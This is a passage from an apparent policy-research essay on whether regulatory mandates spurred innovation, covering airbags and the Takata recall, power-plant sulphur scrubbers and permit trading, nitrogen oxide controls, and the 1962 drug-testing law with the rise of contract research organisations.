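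Raymond Peck, the agency's head under President Reagan, rescinded the rule in October 1981. He argued that drivers would detach most of the automatic belts, so buyers would pay about $1 billion a year for an uncertain benefit. The insurer State Farm sued. In June 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the agency, mainly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The majority wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost.

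Peck himself helped to keep the suppliers in business. He worked out a plan for the government to buy 5,000 Fords with driver airbags. NHTSA also paid one supplier $458,000 to fit airbags to as many as 500 police cars, and paid another supplier $588,000 to develop a purely mechanical design. These orders were tiny for the car industry, but Albaum thinks airbags would probably have disappeared without government support.

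In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, reinstated the rule, but it would lapse if enough states passed seat belt laws that met federal criteria. Carmakers lobbied hard for such laws, but most of those that passed fell short of the criteria, so the rule survived. In 1987, at Ford's request, the government let carmakers comply until 1993 with an airbag for the driver and an ordinary belt for the passenger. Ford said it could not yet solve the problems of passenger airbags.

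Buyers were still slow to choose airbags. By February 1987 Ford had sold only 749 of its compact cars with the airbag option, which cost about $815. In May 1988 Chrysler announced that driver airbags would be standard equipment, and other carmakers followed. In March 1990 two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia, and both drivers walked away. Chrysler advertised the crash heavily. The number of new cars with driver airbags rose from about 500,000 in the 1989 model year to 2.3 million in 1990. By the 1994 model year 91% of car models had them, over three years before the 1991 law took effect.

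### Deadlines, complexity or demand?

Gerard and Lave blame politics and the way the agencies carried out the rules, and they explicitly reject differences in complexity or cost as the cause. In Lee and colleagues' summary of their argument, the EPA was harder to fight because it needed an act of Congress to move its deadlines, while NHTSA could move its own. (The EPA could grant a one-year extension by itself, and did.) The history of the airbag rule fits this argument well, since Nixon's staff got the first deadline delayed by two years without a vote in Congress.

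Congress also postponed the emission limits repeatedly, but catalytic converters still arrived in 1975. The interim limits probably explain much of the difference. When the EPA delayed the full standard, carmakers still had to meet a weaker one, and they used converters to do so in most of their cars. When NHTSA delayed the airbag rule, carmakers could keep selling cars with ordinary belts, so airbag suppliers had almost no customers. Converters also saved fuel, which gave GM another reason to want them.

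The courts may also have contributed to the delay. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst argue that heavy losses in court helped push NHTSA away from writing rules and towards recalling defective cars by the mid-1980s. The EPA also lost in court in 1973, but emissions were easier to measure than crash protection. A laboratory can collect exhaust and weigh the pollutants, whereas a crash test needs a dummy to stand in for a human body.

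Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a black box. Carmakers had working airbags by 1973, but they and their suppliers still had to develop the sensors, inflators and bags together for many different cars. The strongest evidence for this view concerns passengers, especially children. In 1972, GM-sponsored researchers using baboons as stand-ins for small children reported that airbags could seriously injure or kill the animals when they were tied out of the normal position. Allied said in 1975 that new ways of folding the bag had eliminated the risk to children. But Ford still listed that risk as unsolved in 1986, and until about 1997 passenger airbags killed more children under 13 than they saved.

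Allied was therefore badly wrong, or at least far too confident, whereas Engelhard had been roughly right about converters. The standard made the problem worse because its test required the bag to stop an unbelted adult, so carmakers made bags inflate with more force than was safe for anyone sitting too close. Deaths caused by airbags peaked at 53 in 1997 and fell to 6 in 2002, after carmakers reduced the force and more parents put children in the back seat.

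Even so, airbags saved far more people than they killed. NHTSA estimated that they had saved nearly 14,000 lives by January 2004. They reduced deaths among unbelted drivers by 14%, well below the 20–40% reduction in front-seat deaths that the agency had assumed in 1984.

Complexity is a weaker explanation for the delay on the driver's side. GM's airbags of the mid-1970s worked as expected on the road, although by May 1975 only 44 had inflated in crashes. Lee and colleagues also state the complexity argument without testing it.

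John Graham, a scholar of risk policy, offered a third explanation in his 1989 book *Auto Safety*. He argued that carmakers adopted airbags in the late 1980s mainly because buyers had become willing to pay for safety. Albaum agrees that demand drove the rapid spread after 1988, but says the rule made that demand possible by keeping suppliers in business and putting enough airbags on the road for people to hear about the survivors. There is some support for both views in Europe, where airbags spread without a rule, but only after European magazines began reporting that they saved lives.

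The weak deadlines seem to best explain the collapse of the 1970s, when suppliers were ready to build but had no orders. Demand better explains why carmakers chose airbags over automatic belts around 1990, since either would have satisfied the rule. Without the rule, though, carmakers might well have continued to install neither.

### What the patents add

Lee and colleagues tried to measure how much the two mandates affected invention. They counted 2,108 US patents on emission control and 6,357 on car safety, which companies had applied for between 1968 and 1998. As in their study of emission patents alone, they used equipment cost as the measure of strictness. Their basic model is

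expected patents = exp(*a* + *b* × log(last year's compliance cost) + *c* × total car patents + an adjustment for the year).

If *b* is 0.9, a 10% rise in compliance cost goes with about 9% more patents the following year.

| Type of patent | Patents | *b* | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All car safety | 6,357 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Airbags | 2,342 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Seat belts | 1,483 | 0.39 | No |
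| Emission control | 2,108 | −0.09 | No |

Taken literally, these results suggest that the airbag mandate, which took almost twenty years, encouraged invention and the successful emission limits did not. Lee and colleagues reject that reading of the emission result because the model averages over the whole period, including the 1980s, when the limits barely changed. The study of emission patents alone, which looked at separate periods, did find a link in the early 1970s and early 1990s. Lee and colleagues also present the airbag result as evidence against Graham's view that the market was the main cause.

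The airbag result can't settle that dispute, because the compliance cost includes the cost of the airbags. If buyers wanted more airbags and carmakers fitted them, the measured cost of regulation would rise even if the rule had no effect. The result may also depend on very little data. The researchers used industry totals, apparently one for each year, and gave almost every year its own adjustment, which leaves only a few years from which to estimate the effect of cost.

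After adjusting for cost and overall car patenting, airbag patenting was above its baseline from 1971 to 1973 and below it from 1974 to 1989. Companies seem to have invented most when they expected a mandate soon, and much less once the mandate was in doubt. But patents only measure invention, and the main question is why carmakers did not install airbags they had already invented.

### Takata and the price of an inflator

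Once every new car needed airbags, a few large suppliers made most of them. One was Takata, a Japanese company that also made seat belts and was among those that suggested the interlock to NHTSA in 1970. Around 2000 it began using ammonium nitrate, a cheap compound found in fertiliser and mining explosives, to generate the gas in its inflators. Years of moisture and changing temperatures can damage this propellant so that it burns too fast. The metal inflator may then burst and throw fragments at the car's occupants.

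NHTSA has linked the defect to 28 deaths in the United States, where carmakers have recalled about 67 million Takata airbags. In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to fraud and pay $1 billion. The US Justice Department said the company had given carmakers false test data from about 2000 to 2015. Takata filed for bankruptcy that June.

Price competition contributed to the use of Takata's inflators. Hiroko Tabuchi reported in the *New York Times* in 2016 that GM had asked another supplier, Autoliv, in the late 1990s to match Takata's cheaper design or risk losing GM's business. Autoliv's chemists refused because they thought the compound in Takata's design was too dangerous. Drivers could not compare inflators, and the tests under Standard 208 used new cars, not ten-year-old ones from humid states, so a carmaker could save money on the inflator and still pass.

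Carmakers also press suppliers for lower prices on parts that no law requires, so the mandate alone did not create this pressure. Autoliv faced the same pressure and kept its safer propellant. Takata's fraud made the problem much worse, because carmakers that checked its test results saw false numbers.

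## Did sulphur rules make power-plant scrubbers better or only cheaper?

Price competition made one part of the airbag cheaper and more dangerous. Scrubbers remove sulphur dioxide, which irritates the nose and throat and contributes to acid rain, from the smoke of coal-fired power plants. They also became much cheaper under a mandate, but their performance is easier to check than an airbag's. Since 1970, American power plants have faced three quite different sulphur rules, so researchers can compare how each affected scrubbers.

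### How a scrubber works

Coal contains sulphur, which forms sulphur dioxide when the coal burns. In the most common design, the wet limestone scrubber, the flue gas passes through a tower where nozzles spray it with crushed limestone in water. The sulphur dioxide dissolves and reacts with the limestone. If the operator also blows in air, the end product is gypsum:

2CaCO₃ + 2SO₂ + O₂ + 4H₂O → 2(CaSO₄·2H₂O) + 2CO₂.

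The plant can sell the gypsum for wallboard or dump it. Dry scrubbers use less water, so their waste comes out as a powder. They cost less but remove only 80–90% of the sulphur dioxide, while a good wet scrubber removes 95% or more. Wet scrubbers make up about 87% of world capacity, according to *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005).

London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, but American power companies preferred to build taller chimneys, burn coal with less sulphur, or adjust their operations when the weather trapped pollution. In 1971 only three commercial scrubbers were running on American power plants. Early scrubbers corroded and clogged, and some had to shut down after a few days so workers could clear the deposits with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite.

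### Three rules for one pollutant

| Rule | Main requirement | Ways to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1971, new plants | Emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu of heat | Scrubber, cleaner coal, or both |
| 1979, new plants | Remove 70–90% of the sulphur dioxide, depending on the coal | In effect, only a scrubber |
| 1990, mostly existing plants | Hold a permit for every ton emitted, starting in 1995 | Any method, including buying permits |

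The 1971 rule was a performance standard. A plant burning high-sulphur coal had to remove up to 85% of its sulphur dioxide, while a plant burning very low-sulphur coal might not have to remove any. Power companies challenged the rule in court, arguing that nobody had shown scrubbers worked well enough.

Congress told the EPA in 1977 to require a percentage reduction in sulphur emissions instead, and the agency issued its rule in 1979. The rule named no device, but only scrubbers, of the technologies on the market, could remove 70% of the sulphur, so in practice it worked like a design standard. Even plants burning low-sulphur coal now needed a scrubber. Citing a legal handbook, the economist David Popp writes in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) that the purpose was to protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulphur coal.

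The 1990 law replaced the percentage requirement with a national cap and tradable permits. A company that cut its emissions by more than it had to could sell its spare permits to one that found cuts expensive. The system covered the 263 dirtiest units from 1995 and more than 2,000 from 2000, when the cap fell to about half of 1980 emissions.

### Rules or research money?

Taylor and colleagues asked whether inventors responded more to regulation or to public research funding. They counted patents, added up government research budgets, interviewed experts and studied the papers from an industry conference. Searching by patent class, they found 2,681 relevant American patents from 1887 to 1997. Before 1970 inventors filed no more than four a year, although the government had been paying for research since the 1950s. After Congress provided for national standards in 1970, the number never fell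 below 76 a year.

The busiest years for invention were 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992. Three were close in time to new rules, but 1988 followed a failed attempt in Congress to pass an acid rain law. The experts told Taylor and colleagues that inventors had been preparing for that law. This fits the calculation in which a supplier invests because a rule is likely enough, and it shows that a proposed rule can stimulate invention even if it never passes.

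The researchers then tested how well each explanation fitted yearly patent counts. Periods of new or expected regulation accounted for 39% of the variation in the long series, and 64% in a more carefully selected set of 1,237 patents granted from 1975 to 1996. Public research spending accounted for 4% in the long series and almost none in the selected set. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell's *Effect of Government Actions on Technological Innovation for SO2 Control* (2003) had reported the same basic result.

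The gap between 39% and 4% probably exaggerates how much more the rules mattered than public research spending. The researchers decided when inventors were likely to be responding to each rule, and periods chosen in hindsight will usually fit the data better than a single series of budget figures. The two causes also overlap. Public research spending peaked in 1975 because the EPA wanted to prove that scrubbers worked before the courts heard more challenges to its rule. The researchers could not get figures for private research, which may have mattered more than either.

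Much of what public money achieved also doesn't show up in patents. In 1972 the EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at the Shawnee power plant, and Taylor and colleagues call that test site key to the scrubbers now in use around the world. In 1973 the agency also started a conference where power companies, suppliers and researchers exchanged practical knowledge. Before the stricter rules of the late 1970s, only 20% of the joint authorships at the conference were between people from different types of organisation. That share rose substantially in the 1980s.

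The timing is better evidence than the percentages. For about fifteen years the government funded research without a national limit on sulphur emissions, and this produced few patents and almost no working scrubbers. Budgets were small until 1968, so this was not a full test of what research could do alone. But once power companies had to buy something to cut emissions, similar research seems to have been very useful.

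### Cheaper, and also better?

The number of American scrubber suppliers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s, and costs fell as they and their customers gained experience. Taylor and colleagues analysed 88 plants that had each run a wet scrubber for at least twelve years. Each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled, the cost of running and maintaining them fell by 17%. Part of the saving came from power companies replacing general boiler crews with chemical engineers and specially trained operators.

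The price of a new scrubber fell too. Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, fitted an experience curve,

cost = *a* × (total capacity installed)^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants. To compare like with like, they took a 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulphur coal and a scrubber that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide. Such a scrubber cost about $127 million in 1976, in 1997 dollars. The cost fell by 11% with each doubling of world capacity, so it took about six doublings to halve it. It did roughly halve over twenty years.

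That estimate rests on a handful of cost studies. It also measures what power companies paid, so competition among suppliers may explain part of the fall. It leaves out improvements in how much sulphur dioxide scrubbers remove. The best wet scrubbers had reached 95% by 1989, and a scrubber that removes 95% lets through half as much as one that removes 90%. Breakdowns had also become rare by then. On this evidence, scrubbers became both cheaper and better before permit trading began.

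### What the patents did inside the plants

Scrubber patents peaked before permit trading began, although in economic theory tradable permits should encourage more invention than a fixed requirement. Popp suspected that the type of invention had changed, so he matched patents with data on 180 scrubbers that came into service between 1973 and 1997.

For each year, Popp calculated a stock of knowledge:

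knowledge = sum over past patents of *e*^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − *e*^(−0.25(*s*+1))),

where *s* is the number of years since the grant. The first factor lets old ideas go out of date, and the second lets new ones spread gradually. Together they give a patent its greatest weight after four years. Popp then tested whether scrubbers installed when there was more knowledge removed more sulphur dioxide or cost less to run, allowing for the rules each plant faced and the price of low-sulphur coal.

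| Effect of one patent after four years | Granted before 1990 | Granted in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in sulphur dioxide removed | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| Yearly saving in running costs per scrubber | $4,077 | $6,445 |

The average scrubber cost about $3 million a year to run, so each saving was small, but inventors were producing around 70 patents a year. Popp estimated that a typical pre-1990 patent saved the industry about $6 million over the life of its scrubbers, four times the average research spending behind an American patent. The estimate is probably too high because it includes savings at all 174 scrubbers in that part of the study, although in Popp's model a patent helps only scrubbers installed after it.

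Popp's explanation is that the rules rewarded different things. Like any fixed standard, the 1979 rule rewarded plants for meeting it more cheaply, but not for removing more sulphur than it required. Under permit trading, each extra ton removed left the company with a permit to sell. For a hypothetical plant that would emit 80,000 tons a year without a scrubber, raising removal from 90% to 95% would free 4,000 permits, worth $1.2 million a year at $300 each.

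Plants' purchases fit this explanation well. Of the scrubbers installed under the 1979 rule, 44% removed exactly 90% of the sulphur and only 17% removed more. Of those installed in the 1990s outside the earlier federal rules, 73% removed at least 95%.

It is less clear that permits changed what inventors worked on. Scrubbers that removed 95% already existed in 1989, so plants in the 1990s could have bought better equipment without any new invention. Popp tested whether older patents had been slow to spread by allowing their effect to peak after 17 years, but still found almost no effect. However, his 1990s group has only 26 scrubbers, and anything else that steadily improved removal in that decade could be mistaken for an effect of the patents. Some of his 1990s patents also probably came from the burst of 1988, before Congress created the permit system, because a patent takes about two years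 to be granted.

Popp also concludes that invention after 1990 did more for the environment. That doesn't follow if the cap is fixed, because a company that removes more sulphur can sell its spare permits to another company, which then emits more. A better scrubber makes the cap cheaper to meet, but the air gets cleaner only if the company never uses or sells those permits, or if the government lowers the cap. The evidence only partly supports the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis, since flexibility seems to have improved the scrubbers that plants bought but didn't increase the number of inventions.

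### How suppliers lost their market

The 1979 rule had already brought scrubber makers fewer orders than they expected. It applied only to new or heavily modified plants, which gave power companies a reason to keep old plants running. Scrubber makers made up some of the shortfall by selling in Europe, where a 1983 German rule required scrubbers on large existing plants.

The 1990 law brought thousands of older American units into the market but let them avoid scrubbers. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states much cheaper to ship. Popp cites an estimate that switching fuel accounted for about 55% of the reduction in emissions in 1995 and scrubbing for 45%. Analysts had expected permits to cost $250–350 a ton in the first phase, but the price soon fell to around $100. At that price, the illustrative plant would earn $400,000 a year from the improvement instead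 of $1.2 million.

Makers of dry scrubbers suffered most. During the 1980s they had expected Congress to require cheap, moderately effective equipment at every plant. But under the permit system, a company with several plants could usually comply more cheaply by burning cleaner coal at most of them and fitting a highly effective wet scrubber at one or two. Some wet scrubber orders disappeared too. Power companies cancelled scrubbers for more than 3.6 gigawatts of generating capacity, about seven large plants, according to *New study suggests cap-and-trade results in decreased innovation* (Timmer, 2012), a news article on later work by Margaret Taylor. Berkeley Lab, where Taylor worked, reported that patenting fell to levels not seen since national regulation began in 1970.

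Suppliers therefore lost revenue under a rule that cut pollution at a lower cost than expected. Making a rule more flexible can shrink a supplier industry, even if the rule also becomes stricter overall, because customers no longer have to buy the industry's product.

The fall in patents has other possible causes. An article in Grist argued that the cap was too easy to meet, and that a stricter one would have raised permit prices and encouraged more invention. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell acknowledged that scrubbers may have been too mature by 1990 for any policy to improve them much. In *Adopt or Innovate* (2018), the economist Raphael Calel also considers the state of the technology the most important factor. These explanations could both be true, and data from the American sulphur market alone cannot separate their effects.

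### A check against nitrogen oxides

Power plants also emit nitrogen oxides, which companies can reduce in two main ways. Modified burners cost little and prevent 30–60% of the pollution from forming. Selective catalytic reduction costs more but removes 70–90% of the nitrogen oxides by adding ammonia to the flue gas and passing the mixture over a catalyst, which turns them into nitrogen and water.

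Until the 1990s, American limits on nitrogen oxides were loose enough that power plants could meet them by changing their burners, while Japan adopted strict limits in the 1970s and Germany in the 1980s. Yeh, Rubin and colleagues (2005), in *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies*, compared each country's share of US patents on removing nitrogen oxides from flue gas with its share of all US patents. Japan's relative share rose in the mid-to-late 1970s and Germany's in the mid-to-late 1980s, but the United States had no similar rise. This timing is good evidence that strict rules encourage invention, although three countries are too few to rule out other causes.

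Catalytic systems also became cheaper. Each doubling of the world's capacity cut the price of a new system by about 14% and its running costs by 42%. Adjusted for inflation, the price of the catalyst fell from $830 a cubic foot in 1987 to $220 in 2000, and the catalyst lasted several times longer.

When American regulators demanded cuts of 75–90% across much of the East, they relied largely on permit trading. This time burners were not enough, so power companies ordered catalytic systems. Yeh and colleagues expected American capacity to reach about 100 gigawatts, more than the rest of the world combined. Permit trading can therefore create a large market for suppliers if the cap is too strict for cheaper methods to meet. But patenting by American inventors did not surge, probably because power companies could buy mature technology that firms such as Hitachi and Siemens had developed under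 stricter rules abroad.

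## Did drug approval rules create the testing industry, and at what cost in new drugs?

Since 1962, American drug companies have been unable to sell a new drug until controlled trials show that it works. The rule makes them pay for evidence, rather than for equipment as carmakers and power companies had to, so drug approval is the closest historical case to a law that would require developers to test AI models. A large industry now runs the trials, but critics blame the rule for a sharp fall in the number of new drugs.

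### What the 1962 law required

Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling. It did not have to prove that the drug worked.

Some companies already paid to have their drugs evaluated voluntarily. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes a council, set up by the American Medical Association in 1905, that charged manufacturers a fee to evaluate their drugs. Drugs that passed could carry the association's seal and advertise in its journal. The scheme lasted until 1955. The council had no money for clinical trials and could not require companies to run them.

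Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought prices were too high and advertising was misleading. His bill lacked support until the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, and it caused deformities in more than 10,000 babies in 46 countries, according to Bren's article for the FDA. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it in the United States because the safety data were inadequate. Congress passed a revised bill unanimously in October 1962.

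The Kefauver-Harris amendments required "adequate and well-controlled" studies, run by qualified experts, to show that a drug was effective. The FDA now had to approve each drug before sale, whereas previously a drug could be sold if the agency did not object. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) adds that patients in trials had to give informed consent, and that the agency had to check whether drugs approved since 1938 worked.

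The law is partly a process requirement, since it prescribes a kind of test, but the FDA can also refuse a drug if the trials do not show the claimed effect. A company therefore wants a trial that is good enough to satisfy the FDA and likely to favour the drug.

Critics have emphasized that thalidomide was unsafe, while the amendments' main new requirement was proof of efficacy. A Cato Institute (2024) article quotes two drug researchers who believed the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the American market.

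### Fraud at a testing laboratory

Companies were buying laboratory tests well before 1962. Industrial Bio-Test, founded in Illinois in the 1950s, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for their manufacturers, and became one of the largest American laboratories of its kind. In 1976 an FDA scientist grew suspicious of its records for a rat study of naproxen, a painkiller. Investigators found that the laboratory had replaced dead animals with new ones and reported results from tests it had never run. In 1983 a jury convicted three of its former officials of fraud.

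Regulators had relied on the laboratory's reports for years without checking the records behind them. The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979. The rules required each animal study to have a named director, written procedures and a quality unit separate from the people doing the work. Laboratories also had to keep their raw data so that inspectors could compare it with the final report. These rules made it harder to invent a result, but the manufacturer still chose and paid the laboratory.

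### Who runs the trials?

A contract research organisation (CRO) runs clinical trials, or parts of them, for drug companies. Fanaroff, in *The Rise of Academic and Contract Research Organizations*, dates the first two, Quintiles (now IQVIA) and Parexel, to 1982. Quintiles started as a statistics consultancy, and Parexel started by advising companies on regulation. By 1982, drug companies had spent twenty years meeting the 1962 requirement with their own staff and university researchers.

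In 1988 universities did 80% of the clinical research that industry paid for. By the early 2000s they did 30%, and contract research organizations (CROs) did the rest. CRO revenue rose from $1 billion in 1992 to $41 billion in 2016, or about 17% a year before adjusting for inflation.

The mandate made trials necessary, but Fanaroff attributes their move to CROs mainly to drug companies' need for speed and lower costs. A 1984 law made it much easier to sell generic copies once a patent expired, so companies lost protected sales for every month they spent on trials. By some estimates, the loss was over $1 million a day. Universities worked slowly, insisted on publishing the results and charged extra to support other departments. CROs could also keep a large staff busy by moving people between different companies' trials, which a single drug company could not do.

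Other changes brought CROs more work. Biotechnology start-ups had no trial staff. Trials cost less in poorer countries, where CROs could operate more easily than American universities. Automated screening gave companies more candidate drugs, and the number in phase 1, the first stage of testing in people, rose from 386 in 1990 to 1,512 in 2000. *Contract research organizations* (Dimachkie Masri, Ramirez and colleagues, 2012) also found that drug companies began outsourcing to increase their profit margins.

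Most of the growth in CROs' revenue must have come from companies spending more on trials, rather than from outsourcing. If CROs did all of the remaining 20% of industry-funded research in 1988, their move to 70% would, on its own, have multiplied their revenue by 3.5. Their revenue grew about 41-fold between 1992 and 2016. The comparison is rough because the periods do not match exactly and prices rose by about 70% in the later one.

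The FDA did not cause all of that spending either. In the 1980s Oxford researchers ran a trial of the heart drug atenolol with 16,027 patients in 14 countries, supported by the drug's British manufacturer. Other companies saw that a huge trial could persuade cardiologists around the world to prescribe a drug. Doctors had come to expect this kind of evidence, although Fanaroff partly credits the 1962 law for that too.

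The mandate probably helped CROs a second time in the 1990s, when American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on common requirements for drug testing. The amendments had created the demand for trials. Uniform rules made it easier for specialist firms to take over the work, because one firm could then sell much the same service in every large market.

### Did the tests get better?

Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, told Bren that when the law first required controlled trials, most people did not know how to do them. The basic method already existed. In the 1940s the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill had too little of the antibiotic streptomycin for every tuberculosis patient, so he assigned patients to treatment at random. But few researchers had experience with this method, and the FDA had to work out what a good trial looked like.

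The FDA learned much of this by reviewing the evidence for more than 3,000 drugs approved before 1962, with help from the National Academy of Sciences. It eventually had over 1,100 products withdrawn. Reviewers saw nearly every kind of flaw in study design, and in 1970 the FDA drew on this experience to define a well-controlled study in its regulations.

New trials revealed further ways to make a drug look effective. In one, a painkiller had no effect overall, so the investigators split the patients by severity and found an effect in those with moderate or severe pain. In the next trial, they found an effect only in those with mild pain. The remedy is pre-specification, or stating in advance what result will count as success. Without it, a worthless drug tested on 20 separate groups has about a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

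The Anturane trial of 1980 had a subtler fault. It was randomised and double-blind, with about 1,600 patients, and its sponsor, Ciba-Geigy, reported that the drug prevented sudden death after a heart attack. But the company's analysis left out nine patients who died, eight of whom had taken the drug. The company argued that some had not taken their pills properly and should not have been in the trial. When the FDA put the patients back in, the benefit disappeared. The agency rejected the claim, and its rules now require companies to account for every patient.

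Trials also became better at finding the right dose. Researchers used to raise each patient's dose step by step, so the patients who responded worst ended up on the highest doses. This could make a higher dose look less effective than a lower one. In the early 1980s the FDA began urging companies to assign patients to fixed doses at random. Regulators in Europe and Japan adopted the principle in 1993.

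This is strong evidence of technical progress under a mandate, but little of that progress came from the suppliers. FDA reviewers and university researchers developed most of the methods. CROs contributed software for collecting data electronically and made established methods easier to repeat on a large scale. Fanaroff, an academic cardiologist, expects this division of labour to continue.

Drug trials also became more expensive over time, unlike scrubbers, which became cheaper. The cost of clinical research per new drug rose from $104 million in 1991 to $467 million in 2003, adjusted for inflation. Trials had become more complex, and hospitals wanted more money to take part. University researchers have since run some trials for about a tenth of the usual cost by using data that hospitals already collect, but drug companies have been slower to adopt the method.

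### Peltzman's missing drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active compound had not been on the market before. American companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman built a model in which companies introduce more drugs after demand rises. He measured demand by such things as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is hostile to the FDA. His estimate of the law's effect was therefore

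lost drugs per year = predicted − actual = 41 − 16 = 25.

Peltzman then compared the value of keeping ineffective drugs off the market with the value of the effective drugs that never reached it, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained.

The weak point is the subtraction, which counts everything that changed after 1962, except demand, as an effect of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas raise this objection in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Companies may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Toxicology had become more sophisticated, so careful companies would have run more tests even without the law. Thalidomide also made doctors and drug companies more cautious, and the economist Stanley Lebergott thought this would have reduced the number of new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

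Some of the decline also came before the law. The yearly number of new drugs peaked in 1959 and was already much lower by 1962, but Peltzman's average for 1951 to 1962 doesn't show this drop. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the number of new drugs per dollar of research was falling by about 10% a year before 1960, though the estimate is imprecise.

### Were the lost drugs any good?

Grabowski and colleagues found little support for the FDA's first reply, which was that the missing drugs did not matter. The FDA's commissioner said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, but most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline. New drugs' share of sales also fell. Drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20% of the market at the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for those introduced from 1967 to 1971. Peltzman used ratings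 from hospitals, state agencies and the American Medical Association, which suggested that under 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after the law.

That 10% is hard to reconcile with the 1,100 products the FDA removed. Part of the difference is that the agency reviewed many kinds of products, including new combinations of old drugs, while Peltzman's figure covers only new compounds. The experts also often had no controlled trials to rely on, which was the problem the law was meant to solve. Peltzman may therefore have underestimated how many useless drugs the law kept out.

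Some of the losses were serious, though. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while they kept appearing in Britain. From 1962 to 1975 it approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat, both long after other countries had. The backlog in blood-pressure drugs eased partly because the agency put new managers in charge of its heart and kidney division, so some of the delay came from how officials ran the system.

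### The British comparison

Britain offers a better test than Peltzman's projection. It introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Thalidomide, better toxicology and a shortage of easy discoveries should have affected both countries. Grabowski and colleagues compared the number of new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research, setting 1966–70 at 100:

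| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

From 1960–61 to 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the American drug approval law, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. British productivity then began falling faster around the time Britain adopted a similar rule.

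Grabowski and colleagues also estimated the effect with a regression:

log(new drugs ÷ research spending) = *a* − 0.85*D* − 0.10*t*₁ − 0.15*t*₂,

where *D* is 1 from 1962 onwards and 0 before, *t*₁ counts the years up to 1960, and *t*₂ counts the years after that. They took the 0.15 from the British data. The 0.85 means that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by *e*^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions gave a figure as low as 1.8. On these estimates the law accounts for more than a third of the total rise in cost.

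They tried to err on the low side, for example by treating the whole British decline before 1971 as unrelated to regulation, although British companies also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in the United States. But they had only two years of British data from before the amendments, so an unusual year could distort the comparison. They also counted 1962 as a year under the new law, although President Kennedy did not sign it until October. Their estimate is still more credible than Peltzman's, and it suggests that he was right that the law reduced the number of new drugs but overestimated the reduction.

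High fixed testing costs do the most harm to drugs with few buyers. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, which companies neglect because too few patients need them, to the years after 1962. Congress later created incentives for such drugs and faster routes to approval. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* finds that over half of the products approved from 1980 to 2022 used at least one of these special routes, and it credits the reforms with helping to raise the number of approvals. The FDA still required evidence but sometimes accepted an early sign of benefit, such as a lower level of HIV in the blood, so companies could finish their trials sooner.

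### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for devices

The effect of approval rules is easier to isolate for medical devices than for drugs, because the FDA has changed the rules for some types of device and not others. Since 1976 it has put devices into three classes. Class III devices carry the highest risk and generally need clinical evidence. Class II devices usually need only be similar enough to one already on sale, and most Class I devices need no review before sale.

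Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to enter a new device market spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than the companies that followed, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimates the cost of the delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they found it harder to afford the delay.

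The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Device approval times fell considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. The first company seems to bear the delay while the regulator works out how to judge the product, and its competitors then benefit without the same wait. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for early entrants. Stern's explanation, in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, is that drugs resemble one another more than devices do and that the FDA has regulated them for longer.

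Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved a device type to a lower class. He compared each type with similar types that stayed in the same class, before and after the change. He had only 12 cases of moves from Class III to II, including soft contact lenses. Moves from Class II to I covered simpler products such as ventilator tubing.

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
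|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | More than doubled | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| New companies entering | Up about 600%, from 0.1 a year | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
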